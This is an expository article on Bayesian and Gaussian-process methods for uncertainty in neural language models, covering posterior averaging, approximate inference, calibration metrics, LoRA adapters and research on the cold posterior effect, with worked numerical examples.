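# Bayesian and Gaussian-process uncertainty in neural language models: what it adds to point estimates and where it does not help

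## Point estimates, regularisation and posteriors

A neural language model is a network that assigns probabilities to text. Ordinary training finds a single value for each of the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Bayesian methods instead produce a probability distribution over the weights, or over the functions the network could compute, and average predictions over it. Gaussian processes are a convenient family of such distributions over functions. Researchers have applied both ideas to language models, from the recurrent networks in speech recognisers to the small add-on matrices that adapt models with billions of weights. They hope to get more trustworthy probabilities, especially where training data are scarce.

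### How a language model arrives at a probability

The probability of a sentence is a product of next-word probabilities. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Language Modeling for Speech Recognition*, start from this factorisation, which for words $y_1,\dots,y_n$ reads

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

So the network has one job, to predict the next word from the words before it. (Most current models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It turns the preceding text into a vector and computes from that vector one score, a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits $z_k$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

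$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Classification works the same way. For a multiple-choice question, the relevant logits are those of the answer letters, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability. In both next-token prediction and classification, the network is a conditional distribution $P(y\mid x,w)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the next token or class, and $w$ is all the weights.

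Maximum likelihood training searches for the weights $w$ that make the training data $D$ most probable by maximising $\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,w)$. In practice, gradient descent minimises the negative of this sum, the cross-entropy loss. The result is a point estimate, which is a single setting of the weights, and the model's predictions do not account for any uncertainty about that setting.

### Penalties as priors

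A large network can fit a small training set too closely and do badly on new text. The standard remedy is to add a penalty on large weights to the loss, and such penalties have an exact probabilistic reading. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and $P(w\mid D)$ is the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. The denominator does not depend on $w$, so the most probable weights given the data are those that maximise $\log P(D\mid w)+\log P(w)$. These weights are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

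Suppose the prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Then $-\log P(w)$ equals $\sum_j w_j^2/2\tau^2$ plus a constant, and the MAP estimate minimises

$$-\log P(D\mid w)+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

A zero-mean Gaussian prior on the weights gives L2 regularisation, which statisticians call ridge regression when the model is linear. A Laplace prior has density $e^{-|w_j|/b}/(2b)$, with a sharp peak at zero. Its negative logarithm contributes $\frac{1}{b}\sum_j|w_j|$, which is L1 regularisation, or the lasso. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) states both equivalences for neural networks, and *Bayesian Regularization* (Polson and Sokolov, 2019) adds less familiar pairs, such as a Cauchy prior and a logarithmic penalty. A narrow prior gives a heavy penalty and a flat prior gives none, so a flat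 prior in a linear model with Gaussian noise leads to ordinary least squares, as *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) shows.

A model with one weight shows how a prior changes a point estimate. Let each observation equal $w$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let four observations average 1.0. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood is $2(w-1)^2$, so maximum likelihood gives $w=1$. A Gaussian prior of variance 1 adds $w^2/2$ to the loss, and setting the derivative $4(w-1)+w$ to zero gives $w=0.8$. A Laplace prior of scale 1 adds $|w|$ instead and gives $w=0.75$. If the observations average 0.2, the Gaussian prior gives 0.16, while the Laplace prior gives exactly zero because the penalty's constant slope of 1 is steeper than the negative log-likelihood's slope of 0.8 at zero. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) attributes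 these exact zeros to the kink in the L1 penalty and adds that the full posterior under a Laplace prior, unlike the point estimate, is not sparse.

All of these procedures return one weight setting. MAP estimation uses a prior and Bayes' rule but keeps only the location of the posterior's peak. In the example with the Gaussian prior and an average of 1.0, the posterior is Gaussian with mean 0.8 and variance $1/(4+1)=0.2$. Its central 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 1.68, so after four observations the sign of the weight is still uncertain. L2 regularisation returns only the 0.8. Xue and colleagues criticise L1, L2 and MAP training in language models because these methods curb overfitting without representing the uncertainty that remains. With 400 observations, the posterior's standard deviation would fall from 0.45 to 0.05, and this criticism would matter much less.

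### Averaging over the posterior

A Bayesian prediction uses every weight setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\int P(y\mid x,w)\,P(w\mid D)\,dw .$$

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, call this a Bayesian model average and say the equation is uncontroversial because it is "simply the sum and product rules of probability". They also treat ordinary training as a special case, in which a point estimate replaces the posterior with an infinitely narrow spike at one weight setting. Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a network of useful size. Practitioners instead draw $M$ weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, run the network with each, and average the $M$ output distributions.

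Averaging the weights first and running the network once takes less compute than averaging the predictions. This is the posterior-mean prediction, and it differs from the model average because a network is not linear in its weights. For example, two weight settings might be equally probable, with logits for "yes" of 0 and 4 on a yes/no question and a logit for "no" of 0 in both. They give "yes" probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, so the model average is 0.74. If the logit is linear in the weights, the averaged weights give a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. This probability is higher because averaging the weights first ignores the disagreement between the two settings.

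The effect of averaging predictions over a weight posterior, rather than using only its mean, varies considerably. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers with a weight posterior and compared predictions from the mean weights with predictions averaged over 64 weight samples. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100, averaging reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.152 to 0.021, while accuracy rose only from 74.5% to 75.1%. For a different network on TinyImageNet, the gap fell only from 0.053 to 0.049. A result obtained at the posterior mean is therefore evidence about the training method, but little evidence about the effect of averaging.

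Xue and colleagues write the probability of a sentence with the integral over weights outside the product over words, so each draw of the weights scores the whole sentence. Suppose one weight setting gives each of two words a probability of 0.9, and another, equally probable, gives each 0.1. The average sentence probability is $(0.81+0.01)/2=0.41$. Averaging word by word, counting the two settings equally each time, gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The first word should shift belief towards the setting that predicted it well, and only the sentence-level average accounts for this.

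### Four ways to approximate a posterior

The posterior is hard to compute because of the denominator of Bayes' rule, $P(D)$. This is the probability of the data averaged over all weight settings under the prior, an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Each of the usual methods has a different way of avoiding this integral.

Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which doubles the number of quantities to learn. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions coincide. The divergence from $q$ to the posterior contains the unknown $P(D)$, but an identity gets round this:

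$$\log P(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,P(w)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,P(w\mid D)\big).$$

The left side is fixed, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO's first term measures how well weights drawn from $q$ fit the data on average, and its second penalises departures from the prior. The training algorithm draws standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon_j$, sets $w_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\epsilon_j$, and backpropagates the gradient to both $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$. Blundell and colleagues named this procedure Bayes by Backprop. Its weakness is that independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights, or several separate good solutions.

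After training, the Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the MAP estimate, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. In the one-weight example, the loss with its Gaussian penalty has second derivative 5, so the method gives a variance of 0.2, which is exact because that posterior is Gaussian. A network's posterior is not Gaussian, so the result is approximate. Practical versions also approximate the matrix, because its number of entries is the square of the number of weights.

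Dropout is a regulariser that sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero at each training step. It is normally switched off after training, which leaves a point estimate. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input several times with fresh random masks, and averages the outputs. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued in 2016 that this is a form of variational inference in which the masks define the approximate posterior $q$. This interpretation does not guarantee that the uncertainty will narrow as data accumulate, as a posterior should. In the lecture notes of Valdenegro-Toro (2026), *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout shrank in a toy classification problem as the training set grew, but stayed about the same in a toy regression.

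A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, that differ only in their random starting weights and other randomness in training. The prediction is the average of their output probabilities. Wilson and Izmailov argue that this is a good approximation to the Bayesian model average, since separately trained networks reach different solutions that all fit the data. In Valdenegro-Toro's toy comparisons it was the best method overall. Strictly speaking, though, the members are not draws from the posterior. In the one-weight example every member would converge to the same 0.8, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty, although the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.45. An ensemble of five also requires training, storing and running five networks.

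### Gaussian processes

Weights matter only through the function they produce, and a Gaussian process puts the distribution on the function directly. It is a distribution over functions $f$ in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ fixes the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, so that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Given training inputs $X$ and observations $\mathbf{y}$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior at new inputs $X_*$ has a closed form, here in the notation of Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*:

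$$\mathbf{m}_*=K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

$$\mathbf{S}_*=K_{**}-K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{X*}.$$

Each $K$ is a table of kernel values between two sets of inputs, and the prior mean is zero. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how closely the training inputs resemble the new one. With a single observation of 1.0, noise variance 0.25 and prior variance 1, a new input with covariance 0.9 to the old one gets mean 0.72 and variance 0.35. At covariance 0.1, the mean is 0.08 and the variance is 0.99, close to its prior value. Much of the appeal of Gaussian processes is that their predictions return to the prior away from the data.

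These formulas assume Gaussian noise, but a next-word prediction ends in a softmax, so a language model needs a further approximation. Inverting $K_{XX}$ also takes time that grows with the cube of the number of training points, so Xue and colleagues rule it out for corpora of millions or billions of words. They use the equivalent weight-space view, in which $f(x)=\sum_j\lambda_j\phi_j(x)$ is a sum of fixed basis functions with Gaussian coefficients $\lambda_j$. The one-weight model is the smallest case, with a single basis function equal to 1 everywhere. The two formulas applied to its four observations give the same mean of 0.8 and variance of 0.2.

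### Measuring the quality of a probability

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$ over test cases, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right answer. For running text, the usual metric is perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 candidates at every step, one of them right, has a perplexity of 20.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

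$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i\frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big| .$$

If a model gives ten answers, six might have confidence 0.9 and four might have confidence 0.6. If four of the first group are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is $0.9-0.667=0.233$. If two of the second group are right, the gap is $0.6-0.5=0.1$. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, which gives $0.6\times0.233+0.4\times0.1=0.18$. The result depends on the chosen number and placement of bins.

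Users often want to know which answers to doubt. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which gives 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, and 12 pairs are tied, so the AUROC is $14/24=0.58$.

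Changing only the confidences on these ten answers shows how independent the three properties are:

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six, 0.6 on four | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| two-thirds on the same six, one-half on the same four | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on the right ones, 0.98 on the wrong ones (one bin) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

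An improvement in one column is not evidence of an improvement in another. A model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. The model in the last row is severely overconfident, but the right confidence threshold would separate all of its errors from its correct answers.

NLL responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is a proper scoring rule, which Valdenegro-Toro defines as one whose expected value is best only when the prediction equals the true distribution. Accuracy does not meet this definition because it depends only on the top answer, and the third row shows that ECE does not meet it either. In real models, accuracy can improve while NLL gets worse. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of Bayesian fine-tuning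 methods. Ordinary fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy from 51% to 76% on Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions with two options each. Its NLL worsened from 1.66 to 2.61 because the model was very confident when it was wrong. Giving both options a probability of one half would have scored 0.69.

### Splitting uncertainty in two

A model may be unsure of the next word because many words would do, as after "My favourite colour is". It may also be unsure because it has seen too little text of the relevant kind. The name for the first sort of doubt is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the right model were known. Doubt about which model is right is epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. Posterior samples allow an estimate of each by way of entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one:

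$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[P(y\mid x,w)]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(P(y\mid x,w))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, and it measures how much the samples disagree. If two samples both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 and the total entropy still 0.69, but each sample has an entropy of only 0.06, and the remaining 0.64 is mutual information.

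With a single weight setting, the mutual information between the prediction and the weights is zero by construction. A point estimate can have high entropy, but its output doesn't distinguish a question with several reasonable answers from one that is unfamiliar to the model. Making this distinction is the clearest advantage of a posterior over a regularisation penalty, though it is only as reliable as the posterior samples. Valdenegro-Toro points out that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth to check against, since it depends on the model and the estimation method, and that it is hard to separate from aleatoric uncertainty in practice, especially in classification.

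### Temperature scaling and LoRA

Temperature scaling is the least computationally demanding way to repair calibration, and it needs no posterior. It divides all logits by one number $T$, which the user fits on held-out data, usually by minimising NLL. At $T=2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 without scaling. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, the ranking of questions by confidence also stays the same, as does the AUROC, but with more options the ranking can change. Because $T$ is the same for every input, the method cannot lower confidence specifically on unfamiliar questions. It can still remove a general overconfidence, and any Bayesian method said to improve calibration should beat it.

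Most recent Bayesian work on large language models relies on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a pretrained model without touching its original weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W_0$ of size $n\times d$, LoRA freezes $W_0$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ of size $n\times r$ and $A$ of size $r\times d$, so that the layer computes

$$h=W_0x+BAx .$$

The rank $r$ is small. With $n=d=4096$ and $r=8$, the adapter has 65,536 trainable weights against 16.8 million in $W_0$, a factor of 256. Standard fine-tuning produces a point estimate of $A$ and $B$, and Samplawski and colleagues treat fine-tuning with weight decay as the MAP version. A Bayesian adapter puts a posterior on $A$, on $B$ or on both, and averages predictions over it. Training so few weights makes a posterior feasible at this scale, but $W_0$ remains a point estimate, so the average covers only uncertainty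 about what the model learned in fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

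## What the mathematics promises and what it leaves open

Two mathematical results support averaging over a posterior. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the NLL of the averaged prediction is no higher than the average NLL of the individual posterior samples. Bayesian decision theory shows that the Bayesian model average is the best available prediction if the prior and likelihood are right and the posterior is exact. Neither result implies that a Bayesian network will beat a well-tuned point estimate in practice.

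### What Jensen's inequality guarantees

The function $-\log p$ is convex, so its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. If $p_w$ is the probability that weights $w$ give to the right answer, then

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_w[-\log p_w].$$

Suppose two equally probable weight settings $w$ assign the right answer probabilities $p_w$ of 0.9 and 0.5. Their NLLs are 0.105 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.399. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.7, which has an NLL of 0.357. The gain of 0.042 comes entirely from disagreement between the weight settings and is roughly the variance of $p_w$ divided by twice its squared mean. It vanishes when the settings agree, as they tend to in large models.

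However, a typical posterior sample is a weak baseline, because sampling deliberately moves away from the low-loss weights that training aims for. If the trained network in this example gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, its NLL is 0.223, which easily beats the average. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found that individual posterior samples were worse than ordinarily trained networks, but the average of hundreds of samples was better. On corrupted images, averaging no longer made up the difference. Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that averaging will offset the increase in loss caused by sampling noise.

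### When averaging is optimal

The stronger result needs a stronger assumption. Suppose the true weights come from the prior, and the network with those weights generates both the training data $D$ and the test case. Given $D$, the answer $y$ then has exactly the distribution $P(y\mid x,D)$ of the Bayesian model average. Any other prediction $q$, including a point estimate with a carefully fitted temperature, has an expected NLL that is higher by

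$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q\big)\ge 0 .$$

This result holds on average over the problems that the prior could generate, so a point estimate can still predict better on a particular dataset. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, checked the result on small networks with data generated from their own prior, and the exact posterior predicted best.

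Real data do not come from a Gaussian prior over network weights. A realistic case for averaging therefore requires that the prior puts enough weight on good functions, that the likelihood describes how the labels arose, and that the approximate posterior is close to the exact one. If any of these assumptions fails badly, the proof no longer applies, and only an experiment can show whether averaging still helps.

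### A temperature for each input

For a yes/no question, suppose the posterior makes the logit Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The average probability has no closed form, but replacing the logistic curve with the similar probit curve gives a good approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

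With $\mu=2$ and $s=2$, the probability of "yes" at the mean logit is 0.88. The square root is 1.60, so averaging shrinks the logit to 1.25 and the probability to about 0.78. The answer is still "yes". For this one question, averaging has done what temperature scaling with $T=1.6$ would do. Other questions with the same mean logit get other temperatures:

| Standard deviation of the logit | Probability at the mean | Probability after averaging | Equivalent temperature |
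|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 2.70 |

A posterior thus works like a temperature that depends on the input. Ordinary temperature scaling would give all three questions the same confidence, whereas averaging over the posterior can rank them, which might improve AUROC. In this Gaussian case the equivalent temperature is never below 1, so averaging can reduce overconfidence but makes underconfidence worse.

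A posterior beats one well-chosen temperature only if its variance is larger where the model errs more often, and nothing in the formula ensures this. Suppose every question in a test has a mean logit of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the questions and 4 for the other half. If the model is right on 87% of the low-variance questions and 68% of the high-variance ones, the posterior's probabilities are correct and its NLL is 0.507. The best global temperature gives every question a confidence of 0.775, for an NLL of 0.533. If the model is instead right on 77.5% of both kinds, the posterior's NLL rises to 0.561 and the global temperature's stays at 0.533.

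### The cold posterior effect

One way to test the assumptions is to change the width of the posterior and see whether predictions improve. Researchers do this with another kind of temperature, which acts on the distribution over weights instead of on the logits:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(P(D\mid w)\,P(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the Bayesian posterior. Below 1 it is a cold posterior, which is narrower than the data and prior justify, and as $T$ approaches zero it concentrates on the MAP estimate. In the one-weight example, whose posterior has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2, a temperature of 0.1 keeps the mean and cuts the variance to 0.02. This has the same effect as counting each observation ten times and making the prior ten times as strong. If the model is right and the inference is exact, lowering the temperature below 1 should do harm on average.

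Wenzel and colleagues found that lowering the temperature $T$ improved predictions. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and sampled its weights with stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, which adds noise to gradient descent so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at its peak. At $T=1$ the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single ordinarily trained network. They were better below about $T=0.1$, even at $T=0.0001$.

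In the second experiment, a network with convolutional and recurrent layers classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative after training on 20,000 of them, using at most 100 tokens of each. The best temperatures lay between roughly 0.01 and 0.2. The network overfitted, and Wenzel and colleagues reported the ordinary baseline's best test score from any epoch (one pass through the training data). This selection gave the baseline an advantage, but it cannot explain why cold posteriors beat the posterior at $T=1$.

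To find the cause, they tested the sampler, including against a more exact method on small networks, and found no error large enough to explain the effect. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because networks drawn from it assigned most CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. They also found that many earlier papers on Bayesian networks had sharpened the posterior, sometimes through a bug in the code, and they knew of no published network that did well at $T=1$.

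### Longer and more exact sampling

Izmailov and colleagues responded with a sampler that needs far more computation, full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It uses the whole training set at every step and rejects steps that would bias the result. Given enough time, its samples come from the true posterior. On CIFAR-10 it took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, spread over 512 specialised processors.

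At $T=1$, without data augmentation, the HMC average classified 89.6% of test images correctly. An ensemble of 50 networks reached 88.5% and a single network 83.4%. On IMDB, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and NLL of the six temperatures tried, although colder posteriors had slightly lower ECE. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the IMDB code of Wenzel and colleagues with its default settings, they got an accuracy of 0.855 and an NLL of 0.35 at $T=1$. The original paper had reported 0.81 and 0.45. The evidence that text classifiers need a cold posterior is therefore weak.

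The CIFAR-10 effect reappeared in their rerun only with data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. With augmentation, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1%. Without it, the same change lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2%. They concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of augmentation.

This is a stronger defense of the Bayesian posterior as an object of study than as a practical method. The ordinary network that Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10, above the 89.6% that HMC achieved without it. The two setups differ in other details, including the number of training images. Even so, augmentation, a standard technique that does not fit neatly into Bayes' rule, helped at least as much as a nearly exact posterior and took a tiny fraction of the computation.

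### Labels with too little noise

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, traced the effect to the way people build datasets. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently, and the dataset keeps only the images on which all of them agree. The probability that everyone chooses label $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x,w)^S ,$$

so each label in the finished dataset carries the evidence of $S$ labels. Compare a network that gives the right label 0.9 with one that gives it 0.6. A single label favours the better network by a factor of 1.5. Ten agreeing labels favour it by a factor of 58. A standard likelihood counts only one label, and a temperature near $1/S$ roughly restores the missing evidence.

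Aitchison tested this on galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 volunteers. Cooling the posterior changed the test error by a factor of about three in a set restricted to the images with the most agreement, but by only about 20% in a random set. On CIFAR-10, training with about 50 human labels per image instead of one almost removed the effect, and adding random errors to the labels eventually reversed it. The 50-label test is not fully independent, because 50 labels strengthen the likelihood much as a low temperature does. Aitchison acknowledges this and replies that a Bayesian should condition on all the labels anyway. Aitchison also advises suspicion when a network needs a very low temperature, because the fault may be in the prior or the inference.

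Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, located the problem in the softmax likelihood itself, which has no setting for how noisy the labels are. Suppose that before seeing a label, every set of probabilities over $C$ classes is equally plausible for an image. After one label, the expected probability of that class is $2/(C+1)$. With 100 classes this is about 2%, an absurdly low confidence if the labels are almost always right. Tempering the likelihood acts like seeing the same label $1/T$ times, which gives

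$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T}.$$

At $T=0.01$ and $C=100$, the expected confidence is 50.5%. A real network's prior is not uniform over sets of probabilities, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions of a network's behavior.

The same reasoning explains the role of augmentation. If training picks one of $K$ altered copies of an image at random each time, each copy contributes its likelihood raised to the power $1/K$. This divides the label's evidence among $K$ images, which amounts to a warm posterior on the enlarged dataset, and a temperature of $1/K$ corrects for it. Kapoor and colleagues also replaced the softmax likelihood with one that explicitly assumes training labels are reliable. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the standard likelihood did best at $T=0.001$, while accuracy with the new one hardly depended on temperature.

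Wenzel and colleagues treated a cold posterior as a departure from Bayesian inference. Kapoor and colleagues argue that it can represent a modeler's beliefs more faithfully, because it corrects a likelihood that doesn't match those beliefs. Both explanations depend on nearly noise-free labels, such as the answer key of a multiple-choice test. Running text is noisier, since many next words are reasonable and the corpus records only one. This reasoning implies that a model fine-tuned to pick answers needs a cold posterior more than one trained to predict the next word.

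### When the approximation causes the problem

Most Bayesian language models do not use HMC. Many use variational inference with independent Gaussians (a factorised or mean-field posterior), which can produce a cold posterior effect even when the prior and likelihood are correct. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved this for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*.

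A two-weight model shows how a factorised posterior can misrepresent uncertainty. Let the prediction be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with a prior variance of 1 on each weight, and let all four training inputs be $(1,1)$ with noise variance 1. The data then determine the sum of the weights fairly well but contain no information about their difference. The exact posterior captures this with a negative correlation between the weights, which a factorised posterior cannot have.

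| Test input | Exact variance of the prediction | Factorised variance |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, like the training data | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| $(1,-1)$, unlike the training data | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The factorised posterior is too uncertain about familiar inputs and much too certain about unfamiliar ones. A temperature of 0.56 corrects the variance for $(1,1)$, but it lowers the variance for $(1,-1)$ from 0.40 to 0.22, when the correct value is 2. Odgers and colleagues found more generally that cooling brings predictions closer to the exact ones on data like the training set, while a warmer posterior is needed for unfamiliar data. Tuning the temperature on ordinary validation data may therefore remove the uncertainty that the posterior was supposed to add.

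*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate inference methods and four families of prior on three image datasets, all without data augmentation. The cold posterior effect depended heavily on the method and little on the family of prior. It was strong for factorised variational posteriors, mixed for the Laplace approximation, and weak for ensembles trained to push their members apart. The factorised methods were also the least accurate, even at their best temperatures. The tuning budget was small, and the comparison selected settings by accuracy, which may have hurt some methods' calibration. Still, the result qualifies the verdict of Izmailov and colleagues, because removing augmentation was enough to avoid the effect with nearly exact inference but not with more practical approximations. In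 *Priors Matter* (2025), colder posteriors also helped outside image classification, improving the scores of Bayesian agents that learned simple video games.

### How much a factorised posterior can represent

Independent Gaussians have a further limit in shallow networks. Foong and Burt (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They showed that in some simple cases, neither independent Gaussians nor Monte Carlo dropout can make such a network confident in two separate regions of its input space and much less confident in the gap between them. Exact inference does not have this defect. For a language model, the gap might be a kind of question that falls between two kinds in the fine-tuning data.

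Wide networks have a different problem. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) proves that, for some activation functions, the best factorised Gaussian makes the same predictions as the prior once the network is wide enough. This happens because the ELBO's penalty for departing from the prior outweighs its reward for fitting the data. The theorem, as Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) restate it in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, assumes a fixed dataset and activation functions that are odd and have bounded slope, such as tanh. It does not cover ReLU, which is not odd.

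A common remedy is to multiply the KL penalty in the ELBO by a number below 1, which amounts to tempering the likelihood alone. Wenzel and colleagues list published multipliers from one half down to 0.00001. Zhang and Randrianarisoa analysed this remedy in a linear network with one hidden layer of $M$ units. Shrinking the multiplier in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ can recover the exact posterior's mean prediction, but the variance stays at its prior value. Shrinking it in proportion to $1/M$ can recover the variance, but the mean becomes the unregularised least-squares fit, so no multiplier of this form recovers both. A LoRA update $BAx$ has the same algebraic form, with the rank in place of $M$, but a rank of 8 is far from the wide limit, so adapters need not suffer the same collapse.

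In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argued instead that deep networks do not need complicated weight posteriors. They proved that a deep network with a factorised posterior can produce a distribution over functions similar to that of a shallower network with correlated weights. This is possible because multiplying weights across layers can introduce correlations even when the individual weights are independent. For example, if $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$ are independent weights in two successive linear layers, the network's effective weights are $ba_1$ and $ba_2$, which are generally correlated because they share the factor $b$.

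These results are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues showed what a deep factorised posterior can represent, and Foong and Burt also proved that good approximations exist in deep networks. But maximising the ELBO may not find them, and in Foong and Burt's experiments similar failures persisted in deeper networks. The HMC runs measure the remaining error. On CIFAR-10, a factorised posterior chose the same class as HMC for 88.8% of test images, compared with 91.5% for a deep ensemble. It still classified 86.5% of them correctly, three points more than the single network. A poor approximation to the posterior can still be a useful way to average predictions, but its success is then weak evidence for the Bayesian argument behind it.

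### The case for continuing

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, accept many of these difficulties but argue that large-scale AI still needs Bayesian deep learning. They point to uses that benchmark accuracy does not measure: deferring to a human expert when a model is unsure, choosing which examples to label, and weighing errors that differ in severity. They make their strongest case for fine-tuning large pretrained models, where data are often scarce and a point estimate leaves out the most uncertainty.

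Their opening illustration is less persuasive. They asked two chatbots whether "osmium tetroxide" was the right name for a molecule that is actually sulfuric acid. Both answered yes, one with 100% confidence and the other with 90%. This is overconfidence, which temperature scaling might also reduce. A posterior would be worth the extra computation if its samples gave different answers for this molecule and the same answer for molecules the model identifies correctly.

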